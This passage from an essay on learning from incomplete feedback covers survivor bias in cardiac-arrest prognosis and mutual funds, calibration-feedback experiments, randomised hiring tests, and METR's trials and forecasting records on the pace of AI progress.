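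Many of the Korean and Italian patients with fewer warning signs recovered well. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of the number of signs, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian patients recovered well, compared with at most one patient in the groups whose support doctors had withdrawn. The paper's abstract presents these as figures for patients with an unclear prognosis, but they include patients with two or more signs, none of whom recovered. Without those patients, the recovery rate was 37% in Korea (55 of 148) and 46% in Italy (43 of 94).

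The comparison doesn't establish that four in ten of the similar patients who died would have recovered. The researchers found Korean matches for 60% of the patients and Italian matches for only 33%. The doctors may also have seen signs of decline that the data don't include, and other illnesses or a patient's wishes may have influenced some decisions. Still, these hidden differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

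Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) avoided matching in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* by following 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had recovered well. In the first week, 5 of the 29 recovering patients who had a reflex test had lacked the eye reflexes that doctors look for, and one patient who recovered had shown two warning signs. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them recovered. With only 16 patients, a true recovery rate of up to about 17% could plausibly produce the same result, but the result agrees with those from the larger Korean and Italian groups.

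Leaving out patients who died after early withdrawal of life support could have biased this study, so Goetze and colleagues compared 39 of them with the rest. In the second week, 48% of the withdrawal patients who were tested lacked a normal brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients who stayed on support and did badly, and none of those who recovered. A statistical model estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 withdrawal patients with complete data. Doctors in these hospitals therefore seem to have withdrawn support mainly from patients with very little chance of recovery, although nobody can check the model's predictions for patients who died after withdrawal.

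These studies agree more than they first appear to. A self-fulfilling prediction seems to do little harm when a patient has several warning signs, because it would probably have come true anyway. It is much more dangerous when the signs are unclear, and doctors can't learn to tell the two situations apart by observing deaths after withdrawal.

Among the matched patients with two or more signs who stayed on life support, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy survived, all with severe disability. Some families may reasonably choose withdrawal despite a small chance of recovery, so a wrong prognosis does not always mean a wrong decision. But families need an accurate estimate of that chance, and doctors cannot get one simply by counting how many of their patients died.

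### Funds that closed

Researchers can recover almost all of the missing outcomes for mutual funds. A fund that closes or merges into another usually disappears from the lists that investors consult, but records of its earlier prices still exist. In *Survivor Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996), Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake used such records to follow all the funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received.

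They estimated that looking only at surviving funds inflated the average risk-adjusted return by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Suppose the survivors returned 6% a year and the full group 5.1%. An investor who put in £10,000 would expect about £32,100 after 20 years based on the survivors' return, but the full group's average return would give about £27,000.

The estimate measures an error in the data, which may differ from the error in investors' beliefs. Some investors may already allow for closed funds, while others may look only at the top performers and make a much larger error. As with Denrell's failed firms, including the closed funds corrects the average but doesn't show which fund will do well next.

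### Bad feedback or an unpredictable task

Unlike laboratory experiments, studies of real jobs can measure how large a distortion is in practice, but they make it harder to tell why a professional judges badly. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a predictable environment and a chance to learn it, are often both unmet.

Calibration can partly show whether errors come from an unpredictable task, because people can be well calibrated even when they can't predict individual outcomes. Anyone can correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads without being able to predict the toss. Similarly, a doctor who couldn't tell which coughs were pneumonia could give every patient the base rate. The clinic doctors' very high estimates therefore need another explanation, such as a lack of useful feedback or a preference for caution, whereas the weather forecasters' weaker discrimination could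 simply reflect the difficulty of predicting rain.

Miscalibration doesn't prove that the feedback was bad. Kahneman, for instance, stayed confident in his army assessments despite accurate feedback. Calibration is also harder to test when events are rare, because a doctor needs hundreds of cases to tell a 1% chance of recovery from a 3% chance.

Experts who know the odds of an unpredictable outcome should give roughly the same probability when they see the same information. Elmer and colleagues used a seven-level scale, from no chance of recovery to more than 50%. In 19% of cases, experts who had seen the same information differed by at least three levels. Randomness in the patients' outcomes can't explain this, so at least some of the experts had not learned the right odds. The disagreement doesn't show which experts were wrong, or whether better feedback would have brought their estimates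 closer.

How predictable an outcome is can depend on when someone has to decide. Goetze and colleagues repeatedly scored patients' responses to sounds, touch and other stimuli. The first score didn't separate patients who would recover from those who wouldn't, but the best score within 14 days did, with a median of 17 out of 23 for those who recovered and 4 for those who didn't. Adding the best score to the other signs raised the model's chance of correctly ranking a pair of patients, one who recovered and one who did badly, from 89% to 93%. A doctor who withdraws support on the fourth day may conclude that no test could have settled the case, when another week would have made the answer much clearer.

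## Experiments on repairing feedback and training intuition

Emergency room doctors rarely find out what happens to their patients, because the patients go home or move to another ward. Hogarth used this as an example of a wicked learning environment in *Educating Intuition*. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* suggests that a hospital could make this environment kinder by sending the doctors each patient's later results and giving them time to review the cases.

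This repair works because the outcomes exist and only have to reach the right person. But an applicant whom nobody hired has no work record for an employer to request. Hogarth and colleagues recommend creating kind environments, but the method has to suit the problem, since simulations, summaries of past accuracy, warnings about selected evidence and deliberate tests each correct a different one.

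### Simulated experience

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. The player can then keep the first choice or switch to the other closed door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, but many people feel that the odds must be even. Playing a few games can correct that feeling. Someone who plays ten games without switching and ten with switching has about a 91% chance of winning more often by switching.

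Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when this kind of experience leads to more accurate probability judgments than a written description does. According to Soyer's working paper *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, in the first of two experiments, people with varying amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known problems with and without watching a simulation produce outcomes one at a time. The problems included Monty Hall and a question about whether a large or a small maternity ward has more days when well over half the babies are boys. (The small one does, because small samples vary more.) In the second experiment, people used a regression analysis, a statistical estimate of how one quantity depends on others, to judge investments. After the simulations, even people without statistical training gave accurate answers in both experiments, and many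 preferred the simulations.

In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) took the same approach with 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11. Half of each group read the problems as text with probabilities. The other half also watched an experimenter shuffle a deck of cards that represented the cases, draw them one by one and lay them out in groups. Everyone earned €1 for each correct answer.

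Two of the four problems required Bayesian reasoning. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people have an illness. A test detects 8 of them but also gives a positive result for 9 of the 90 healthy people, so only 8 of the 17 people who test positive, or 47%, are ill. The other two were conjunction problems, in which people often judge that someone is more likely to have two traits than to have one of them, which is impossible. The table shows the share of correct answers.

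| Group and problem | Read a description | Also watched the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, Bayesian | 18% | 79% |
| Adults, conjunction | 48% | 95% |
| Children, Bayesian | 3% | 53% |
| Children, conjunction | 19% | 84% |

Children who watched the cards did better than adults who only read the text. But the card groups also answered in counts instead of probabilities, the whole sample stayed on the table, and adults had an experimenter beside them only if they were in the card group. *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which written counts alone raised the share of people who solved Bayesian problems by about 20 percentage points. That would explain about a third of the adults' 61-point gain.

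A clearer presentation can also help without any simulation. In *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly*, James, Friedman and colleagues had 77 people make 30 decisions each in variants of the game. Some variants combined the chances of the two doors the player hadn't picked, which made the advantage of switching obvious and raised the share of rational choices from around 40% to over 80%. Simulated experience may therefore have little advantage over a good description.

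A more basic limit of simulations is that the model may be wrong. To simulate something is to run a model of it, as the online chapter *Basic simulations* explains. The model for Monty Hall is correct because the rules are known exactly. But in *Communicating forecasts*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) propose that forecasters give decision makers simulation models to let them experience how often each outcome occurs. The user then depends on the forecaster's assumptions. If a forecaster builds a model from surviving mutual funds alone, an investor could run it 10,000 times and still learn the inflated average.

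Simulated experience could make this error harder to correct. People in the 2011 experiments were both accurate and confident, but they might be just as confident after using a bad model. A correct model can also mislead someone who runs it too few times, because an event with a 1% chance per run has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 runs.

### Feedback on confidence

People could also learn from their own record if they knew how often they had been right. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested whether several kinds of feedback made people less overconfident. Participants played a new lawyer predicting whether each prospective juror thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a 1993 survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party,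 drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex, then gave a prediction and a probability from 50% to 100% that it was correct.

Most participants could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right for 74% of the jurors in the experiment. Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether overconfidence makes people ignore such aids. In an earlier study they describe, emergency doctors used an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease on only 2.8% of patients once its use became optional.

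In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Some learned the right answer after each of the first 120. This outcome feedback was immediate, accurate and complete, as in a kind environment, yet it made no significant difference to overconfidence in the test. Students who had received feedback but had no access to the equation were right 62% of the time but thought they were right 75% of the time.

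The sample was large enough to reveal the problem. The gap was 13 points, while the standard error of a score over 120 jurors is about 4 points for someone who is right 62% of the time. But to notice the gap, students would have had to track both their share of correct answers and their average stated probability. Single answers may also have been hard to learn from, because even the best rule fails for some jurors and people may abandon it when it does.

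In the second experiment, some of the 148 paid participants had their results tallied for them. After the first 120 jurors, they saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their percentage of correct answers, overall and for the cases where they had agreed or disagreed with the equation. They had to say whether each graph showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. This ordinary calibration feedback also had no significant effect.

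In the third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. After viewing the graph, students had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, whether they were overconfident, and how far and in which direction they should adjust. They could look at the graph again but could not continue until every answer was right. The table shows overconfidence in the final test, measured as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

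| Type of feedback | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback, no equation | 15 points | 13 points |
| Outcome feedback, equation available | 12 points | 11 points |
| Ordinary calibration feedback | 7 to 8 points | 6 points |
| Enhanced calibration feedback | 10 points | 6 points |

Only the enhanced feedback had a significant effect. It reduced overconfidence by raising accuracy from 64% to 68%, because students consulted the equation for 68% of jurors instead of 48%. Average confidence was 74% with or without the enhanced feedback. If students had always followed the equation, their confidence would have been about right.

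A smaller check without the equation shows more clearly how the feedback affected confidence. Average confidence was 71% with the enhanced feedback and 75% without it, while accuracy barely differed. Overconfidence was about 13 points instead of 19, so most of it remained. In the main experiment, students given the enhanced feedback still overestimated, by an average of 34 points, how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation.

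The extra questions also may not have caused the larger reduction in overconfidence. Ordinary feedback reduced overconfidence by about 1.5 points and the enhanced version by about 4, but the standard error of the difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 2 points, so chance could explain it. The third experiment also had a shorter training phase, without outcome feedback or the equation. Sieck and Arkes cite an earlier study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which one session of 200 questions followed by intensive feedback improved calibration, and further sessions added little. That result supports the general approach but doesn't show which part of the feedback matters.

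### Warnings about selected evidence

People need to know what is missing when someone else has chosen the evidence. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) first showed that fund companies advertise their better performers. The median performance rank of the advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile.

A fund's good record is weaker evidence of skill if the company had many funds to choose from. Suppose results are pure luck. A single fund has a 5% chance of finishing in the top 5%, but a company with 20 independent funds has a 64% chance of having at least one top fund to advertise.

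In one experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised fund results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another, which involved a large, well-known company, a simple cue about all the funds the company could have picked from corrected the error, although people's ability to reason statistically also mattered. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection but tend not to think about the cases they can't see.

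General warnings seem less useful. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton note in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance* that investors tend to choose funds by past results, even though regulators require a disclaimer that past performance doesn't predict future returns. Perhaps the disclaimer is weak because it doesn't mention the company's other funds, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results of the funds they see.

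Even a specific warning may not be enough. In Lifchits and colleagues' experiment, the people who bet on start-up founders knew how the researchers had picked the examples, and the examples swayed them anyway. But these participants learned nothing about the companies left out. People may correct for selection more easily when they can picture the full set than when they know only that the examples were selected.

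### Deliberate tests

A warning can make Manager A aware that the rejected applicants are missing, but A still won't know how they would have done. A could find out by hiring some of them at random. Suppose A has 1,000 posts to fill from 5,000 applicants. As before, 70% of the applicants A chooses would succeed, compared with 45% of those A rejects. A reserves 100 of the posts for applicants drawn by lottery from the rejected group.

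About 45 of the 100 will succeed, whereas A's own choices would have produced 70 successes. The test therefore reduces the expected total of successful hires by 25, from 700 to 675. In return, A can estimate the success rate of rejected applicants, which the ordinary records don't show, to within about 10 percentage points.

A can then use the earlier equation to estimate the base rate at 50%, give or take about 8 points. If all 1,000 posts had gone to random applicants, about 500 would have succeeded, so using A's judgment to fill every post yields about 200 extra good hires. That is one extra good hire for every 25 interviews, although the margin of error means it could take between 18 and 42. The firm can use this estimate to decide whether the interviews are worth the money.

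A smaller test would lose fewer good hires but be much less precise. Hiring 20 people by lottery would result in 5 fewer good hires, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If 45% of them succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 67%. That range barely excludes 70%, the rate at which A's choices would be no better than a lottery.

As with the waiter's experiment, the test does no harm on average if A has no skill. If A has skill, each lottery hire lowers the expected number of successful hires by the difference between the two success rates, which is what A is trying to measure. A must let the lottery choose, because picking the most promising rejected applicants would make the rejected group as a whole look better than it is.

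Manager B, who picks at random but gives every hire a mentor, needs a different test. B would have to hire some rejected applicants by lottery and give them mentors too. About 80% of them would succeed, the same as B's own choices, so B would learn that the choices added nothing, without losing any good hires. To measure the value of mentoring, B would have to withhold it from some randomly chosen hires, and would lose 0.3 good hires, on average, for each person left without a mentor.

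These sums include only the employer's losses. A failed test may harm other people, as when a judge releases a dangerous defendant. One compromise is to use the lottery only for borderline cases, where the judge has little confidence in either decision. This reduces the losses and is easier to defend, but it reveals nothing about the people the judge was surest about rejecting.

### Training people to find their own feedback

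In *Cognitive Transformation Theory* (2009), Klein and Holly Baxter argued that kind training, in which trainers supply clear feedback, can weaken people's ability to find feedback for themselves in the field. For example, a nurse might train on a simulator that marks every diagnosis within seconds. On a real ward, she may have to call another department the next day to learn whether she was right. If the answer always came to her in training, she may never get into the habit of calling.

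This objection fits Hogarth's own framework. The simulator provides feedback and the ward doesn't, so the learning setting gives no practice in learning without feedback, which the target setting demands. The nurse could learn to recognise symptoms perfectly in the simulator and still be unprepared to keep learning on the ward.

A defender of Hogarth could answer that this is a reason to add to the training, not to make its feedback worse. Trainers could begin with immediate marks, then delay them, and finally require trainees to find the results themselves. Hogarth also wanted people to question their feedback. In his checklist for assessing an intuition, which Commoncog reproduces, he asks how clear and quick past feedback was, and whether a self-fulfilling prophecy could have biased it.

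The defender could add that skill at finding feedback helps only if accurate feedback exists, and Manager A has nobody to call about the rejected applicants.

Sieck and Arkes's experiments don't settle the dispute. The researchers removed feedback before the final test, but they gave the test soon after the training, and participants had no way to seek feedback. A better experiment would train one group with automatic feedback, require another group to seek it, and compare the two groups' judgment after several months at work.

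### Varied cases and wicked feedback

Cedric Chin, who writes Commoncog, objects that people confuse wicked environments with ill-structured domains, in which the same concept takes very different forms from case to case. Estimating how long new software features will take is ill-structured, because the time depends on the state of the existing code, the difficulty of the task and what the team knows. The engineer who makes the estimate still finds out how long each feature took. In contrast, a pupil whose algebra homework nobody marks is learning a well-structured subject without feedback.

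Chin's objection applies mainly to the popular version of the idea, so Hogarth's defenders can accept most of it. Chin had expected Hogarth to treat wickedness as a fixed property of a domain, because Epstein and Kahneman and Klein had given him that impression. He changed his mind after reading *Educating Intuition*, where he learned that people can choose or build the conditions in which they learn.

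Variety slows learning even when feedback is perfect. Suppose the engineer has made 200 estimates and wants to know how often they were too low. If the features are all alike, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If they fall into 20 equally common and largely unrelated types, the engineer has only ten cases of each, and the margin for each type is about 31 points. More cases will reduce this error, just as they reduce the error from the random noise that Hogarth and colleagues allow in a kind environment. For ill-structured domains, Chin advises studying many individual cases and reasoning by comparing them, without relying on general principles.

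Chin claims that, with effort, people can build kinder learning environments in any domain, which is more optimistic than the evidence supports. One of his examples is the decision journal, in which investors record their reasoning so that they can review it when the results arrive. A journal is a good remedy for late feedback because it preserves what the person thought at the time. But it resembles the calibration feedback that Sieck and Arkes tested, a clear summary of people's past confidence and accuracy, which did not change their behaviour until they also had to work with the numbers. A journal of Manager A's decisions would also still contain no results for the rejected applicants.

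Even a perfect journal would take a long time to become useful to a stock picker. An investor whose picks beat the market 52% of the time would need about 2,500 independent picks for the record to be two standard errors above chance.

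## Trials and forecasting records on the pace of AI progress

Someone who uses AI at work every day gets plenty of experience with it but little feedback on whether it saves time, because they do each piece of work only once and don't see how long it would have taken without AI. Test scores and the results of past forecasts give a less personal view of AI progress, but they also have gaps.

### Developers who felt faster

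METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, supplied the missing comparison with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

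For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. AI had actually increased the time to 119 minutes. The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. These experts were even further off, predicting about 61 or 62 minutes on average.

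The developers had some skill at estimating how long tasks would take. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Programmers get kind feedback on task length because they learn the actual time whenever they finish a task, but no task shows them how much time AI saved. Like the St. Louis weather forecasters, the developers did badly on a question their work gave them no feedback on, despite doing well on one where they had years of it.

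Careful records would not have helped the developers much, because each completed only about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without. If task times varied by half their average, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 26%, enough to hide a 19% slowdown. The researchers could detect the slowdown only by pooling everyone's tasks and adjusting for how hard each one had looked beforehand.

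The reason AI felt faster is less clear. Screen recordings show that developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed.

The developers reported their own working times, and they believed that AI was speeding them up. If this belief biased their reports, it probably made the slowdown look smaller than it was.

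The slowdown is now a historical result, because it was measured with models from early 2025 or before. The participants also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a lot on new or unfamiliar code. The gap between perceived and measured speed is probably the more lasting finding, although it could be larger or smaller with today's tools.

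### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged its results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI.

The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), though both intervals include zero.

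Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, a saving of 23% overall. If the developer withholds all 40 of the tasks that suit AI best, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40, it will measure about 16%. METR's figure is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld, so we can't tell from it how large the error was. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error.

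Withholding tasks distorts the result only if developers know roughly which ones AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgment, since the developers' own experience led them to overestimate the benefit of AI. But someone who expects AI to make a tenfold difference is unlikely to be completely wrong about where it helps, so withholding probably made the second trial's estimate of the saving too low.

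Some task selection had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown might have been smaller if he had included them.

The difference between the two trials is not a reliable measure of how much AI's effect on these developers changed. AI slowed them by 19% in the first trial and sped them up by 18% in the second, less than a year later. But only ten of the original 16 returned, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

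This problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it for half of the experiment, and that half is needed to measure how useful AI is. People who gave up on AI early have the opposite problem. Someone who tried it in early 2025, found it slow and stopped would keep a bad impression, as in the hot stove effect, that became more outdated with every new model.

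### Measuring AI's benefit without taking it away

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions from January 2026 to estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have needed without AI. The estimates suggested that AI sped up the tasks the staff used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but the researcher who made them considers this a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used language models to make similar estimates for engineers' work and reached the same view, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

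AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so there are several ways to measure how much it speeds up their work. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people would have done without AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do once they have it, and the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on data analysis, which AI doesn't speed up. With AI, she spends seven hours on analysis and one hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 16 hours by hand. That work would have taken 23 hours without AI, so she seems almost three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth as much as two hours of analysis, her day's work is worth only an eighth more than before.

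METR (2026) found such a gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI, but estimated the gain in value at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Looking back, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents did different work from the developers in that trial, so both results could be right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

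METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial. If so, people can correct a belief by learning about others' errors, even when their own experience hasn't corrected it. But the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may be less suited to their work.

Counting output avoids asking people how they feel, but the counts still need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. In the simplest version of the model,

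U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8.

AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code, though this figure is very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 gives about 4.4, which lowers U to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. The model also assumes that people divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. The first trial gives a reason to doubt this, because developers usually chose to use AI when they could, even though it slowed them down on average.

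METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoids the problem of withheld tasks. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

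The pilot measures how much more useful one model is than an earlier one. It can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but that is less relevant to questions about the pace of progress. The pilot also covers only one task, and a task with a clear numerical goal may suit AI unusually well.

### Test scores and usable work

AI developers get fast, plentiful feedback from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, AI tries to fix real problems from open-source projects, and automatic tests check each fix. The score accurately counts the fixes that pass, but many people read it as the share of real problems that AI can solve, which also depends on whether people would accept the fixes.

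METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes written by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told who had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

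Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automatic tests did. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting lacks part of the target setting. More test problems would make the score more precise but would not close the gap between the two settings. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better, because scores that are too high for every model can still rank the models correctly.

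Benchmarks can show how fast AI is improving if the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores stays constant. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that the test scores overstated the models' usefulness, but weak evidence that they overstated the rate of progress.

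The comparison may be unfair to the models, because each had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise a fix after comments. Also, the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has since fallen well behind. But newer models can still do better on benchmarks than on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is one employer's standard, and failing to meet it could mean falling just short or far short.

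Scores can also hide progress. A benchmark has a maximum score, so a model that already solves nearly every problem can't score much higher, however much it improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Someone who follows only the scores could therefore overrate what AI can do at work today and underrate how much it has improved recently.

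### Forecasts that have come due

A forecaster who writes down a number and a date can later find out exactly how wrong they were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Several of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel on which Todd served. He compared AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions.

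| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
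| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, although he had expected more progress than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. The advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

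Todd's scoring date may exaggerate the pattern. He published in October 2026, but several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. The best score on a test can only rise, so by October a forecast could already have proved too low, but none could yet have proved too high. Even if half the year-end forecasts were too high, someone who counted only those settled by October would find every one too low. This can't explain the largest misses, though. FrontierMath had reached 94% in September, so a forecast of 32% was already wrong.

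A forecasting record also depends on which forecasts it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the most prominent public predictions about AI. By mid-August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

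These records conflict less than they seem to. Dramatic predictions attract attention, so a list of the most prominent ones will tend to include predictions of too much progress. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right. And with only five cases, one success could plausibly result from a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%.

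Todd's table contains less independent evidence than its number of rows suggests, because most rows depend on the same few AI systems. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. Anyone who guessed that the faster pace would continue could have done well on nearly all these questions, so many successes may reflect one good guess.

### Long horizons and lucky calls

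Forecasters can learn from questions that resolve within months. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and he also underrated small gains on hard tests. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so on a steady trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

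Someone who answers 20 such questions every three months gets 80 results a year, but someone who predicts at age 35 what AI will be like in 30 years gets one result, at 65, when it is too late to improve the method.

Forecasters may learn very little in the years between a forecast and its outcome. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. A year without a solution was as consistent with an estimate of 2027 as with one of 2054. When OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, the researchers got clear feedback only because their estimate was so far off.

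Forecasters can try to earn trust on long-range questions by doing well on short-range ones, but the skill may not carry over. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds, such as conditional questions. One example is how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts can be checked only if the condition comes true, so if each condition has a 10% chance, 100 forecasts will produce about ten results.

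One correct bold forecast is weak evidence of skill, as Denrell and Fang found with economic forecasters. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Schmidt was right, but one correct forecast isn't enough to judge how far to trust his next one. Suppose there are 210 commentators, of whom 10 are well informed and 200 are merely bold. Half of the well-informed ones and a tenth of the bold ones predict a breakthrough, which then happens. Five well-informed commentators and 20 bold ones were right, so someone who predicted it has a 20% chance of being well informed, compared with about 5% for commentators in general. A correct prediction is some evidence of being well informed, but most of the people who made it were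 merely bold. To judge which kind of forecaster Schmidt is, we would need to see his other predictions, including the ones that failed.

A single miss is also weak evidence of poor calibration. Todd calls his own forecast on the mathematics question, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, "woefully off". But if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance to each of 100 events, about seven of them will happen.

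### Forecasts and investment in computing

Bold forecasts of AI progress might also help to bring it about by persuading investors to pay for more computing power, which would produce better AI. The forecasts would then be performative, like the bank's prediction of default. This would happen only if forecasts drive spending on computing and computing drives progress.

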